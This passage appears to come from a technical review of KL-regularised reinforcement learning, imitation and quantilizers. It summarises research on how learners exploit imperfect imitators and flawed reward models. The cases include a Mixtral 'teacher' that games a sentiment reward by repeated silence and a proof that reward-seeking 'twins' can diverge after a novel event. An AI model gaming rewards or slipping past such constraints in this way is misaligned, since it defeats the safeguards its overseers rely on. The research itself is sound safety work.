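So far the base distribution has matched the expert's behaviour exactly, but in practice the learner has to use an imitation. The difference matters most if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, because all the variety in the base distribution then comes from the imitator's uncertainty.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit is unreliable because it keeps the learner close to an imitator of the expert, not to the expert. Even when the imitator is very accurate, the learner can behave very differently from the expert. Suppose a driver never takes route B, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A robot that takes B every day then has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the driver.

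Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the expert and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. The proof works as follows:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the first snowfall on the robot's route.
2. For each model of the expert, imagine a twin that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the estimated reward as effectively as it can.
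3. The twin needs only a slightly longer program. If the addition is 20 bits, the twins together keep about a millionth of the imitator's belief. No demonstration can reduce this share, because each twin makes the same predictions as its original until the event.
4. Once the snow falls, the learner can behave like the twins at a one-off cost of about 14 nats, no matter how long it then continues.

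The doomed copies of the world in the pessimistic agent's safety proof work in the same way, but they keep that agent safe, whereas the twins here let a reward-seeking learner behave in ways the expert never would. More training data hardly helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

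They tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. Another program rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the learner's KL divergence from the base model could not exceed 10 nats in one version and 20 in the other.

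The trained teacher said nothing in many of its turns. If the student also said nothing, the reward program scored the exchange as neutral and gave half marks, which the teacher could collect repeatedly. The teacher used most of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, silence had become the pattern, and continuing it used almost none of the allowance. With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which left room for more turns. In longer conversations, the share of silent turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the allowance per token was smaller.

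Since e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000, a limit of 10 nats allows the trained teacher to always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence, so the base model probably overestimates how likely silence is. As judge, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's conversations over the trained teacher's 85% of the time with the 10-nat limit and 89% of the time with the 20-nat limit.

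The experiment measured quality rather than danger, and a teacher's silence isn't dangerous. It also didn't test the claim that strategies for maximising reward are usually simple, although silence is a simple strategy that happened to earn a high reward here. But the experiment does show a learner using a modest KL allowance to settle into behaviour that the people it imitates would hardly ever show.

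Their remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the expert gives it. If the true model of the expert is among these, the pessimistic probability ν(a) is never higher than the expert's real probability π<sub>E</sub>(a). It follows that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E),$$

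so a learner within its allowance relative to the imitator is also within it relative to the expert. If the driver really never takes B, the pessimistic probability of B is zero, and no finite allowance lets the robot take it. When the models disagree too much for the learner to act within its limit, it asks the expert.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues think that training several models and comparing their predictions may be a step towards it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. The imitator also wouldn't prevent a small KL divergence from making rare events much more likely. If the expert does something fatal once in 1,000 times, a divergence of 6.9 nats is still enough for the learner to do it every time. Designers could instead cap the probability of each action relative to the pessimistic imitator's,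 as a quantilizer does with its base distribution. The learner would then take each action at most 1/q times as often as the real expert, as long as the true model is among the plausible ones.

### Stricter penalties

Several researchers have proposed replacing the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1.$$

The chi-squared divergence has no logarithm, so making a one-in-1,000 event certain gives a divergence of 999, and making a one-in-a-million event certain gives 999,999. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows why this helps when the reward is an estimate. A reward model may be accurate on the base model's usual outputs and wrong elsewhere, and the chi-squared divergence limits how much accuracy the reward model can lose on a new policy's outputs.

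Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also change the penalty, so that it compares how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, known as the policy's *occupancy measure*. A KL penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions in each state. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy by this comparison, but over many doses the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

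They prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the estimated and true rewards under the base policy, and measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true improvement}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{estimated improvement}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 4 and an estimated improvement of 1.8, the true improvement is at least 0.75. The bound concerns average reward, so it can hold for a policy that causes rare disasters if the policy does well enough the rest of the time.

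The experiments covered five tasks, each with a flawed reward. The table gives the true reward on each, with higher numbers being better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
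| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The insulin task comes closest to measuring harm, because its true reward reflects the simulated patient's health while the flawed reward prioritises saving money on insulin. Of the two penalties, KL prevented the disaster in this task, but only chi-squared improved on the base policy. In the language model task, where comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy, the difference between the penalties was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which designers could find only if they had some way to measure the true reward.

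### Choosing cautiously among samples

Best-of-N sampling can also perform worse as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and propose an algorithm that applies a chi-squared penalty while sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's didn't fall. The tests measured correct answers and overestimated reward, but not harm.

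In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this method too conservative, because it can reject answers that are unusual but better. They instead judge each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual answers, so they subtract the prediction error from each answer's estimated reward. They tested this on a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with up to 512 samples per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 512 samples.

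| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer worked better than any method that used the reward model. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. On one question, the penalty rejected a long, wrong answer that also ignored the required format, and on another it favoured a short, correct answer that followed the format. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested only whether answers were correct. A typical answer to a mathematics question is probably decent, but this doesn't show that a typical action is safe.

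### Is rare behaviour suspect?

All these methods assume that what is usual for the expert is safe and what is rare is suspect. The first half has a simple justification. Since the expert's expected harm includes the harm from each action, no single action can cause more than

$$c(a)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{D(a)}.$$

If the expert's expected harm is 0.001 per decision, an action that the expert takes half the time has an expected harm of at most 0.002. An action that the expert takes once in 1,000 times could have an expected harm of 1, or it could be harmless. Rarity alone is therefore not evidence of danger, but we can infer little about a rare action from the expert's overall safety.

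The designers also need to know the expert's expected harm. If the expert has made 10,000 independent decisions without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the expert's failure rate, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could fail up to 0.3% of the time. If the record is misleading and the expert's bound is wrong, the quantilizer's bound is wrong by the same factor.

A suboptimal expert's best actions may well be rare. Suppose a surgeon uses the best technique in one operation in 1,000, because it is new and the surgeon seldom thinks of it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can use it in at most 1% of operations. For it to use the technique every time, the designers would have to set q to 0.001, which would allow up to 1,000 times the surgeon's expected harm. If the surgeon never did any harm, that limit would still be zero, which is why Kosoy's learner can safely make a rare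 action routine. Limits based on frequency are useful when the expert is only nearly safe, but they restrict rare improvements as well as rare mistakes.

Better value estimates can help, but the rarer the best action is, the more accurate they have to be. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that chooses answers using a base model and an imperfect reward model falls short of the best policy by at least

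$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers, and C measures how rare the best policy's answers are. If the base model gives the best answer once in 1,000 times, C is 1,000. An average squared error of just 0.001 then allows a loss of 0.25, where a correct answer might be worth 1.

An action may also be rare only because the situation that requires it is rare. Drivers hardly ever brake as hard as they can, but nearly all of them do when a child runs into the road. A learner that compares frequencies within each situation will classify hard braking as usual there, but if its description of the situation leaves out the child, hard braking will look like a rare mistake. Similarly, penalties on occupancy can discourage the learner from reaching states that the expert seldom reaches, including good ones. For example, a policy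 that kept a patient's glucose steadier than the base policy ever had would be heavily penalised.

The premise fits much better if the expert is nearly optimal, because good actions are then usual. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), which analyses learning from demonstrations with a KL penalty, assumes a nearly optimal expert. If a driver never takes route B, an accurate base distribution gives B a probability of zero. Every limit in this section, except one on the total probability moved, then keeps the robot on route A, even if the bridge is sound. If a less accurate imitator wrongly gives B some probability, a robot under a KL limit might cross the bridge and earn 0.9 a day, but the same error would let it cross a rotten bridge.
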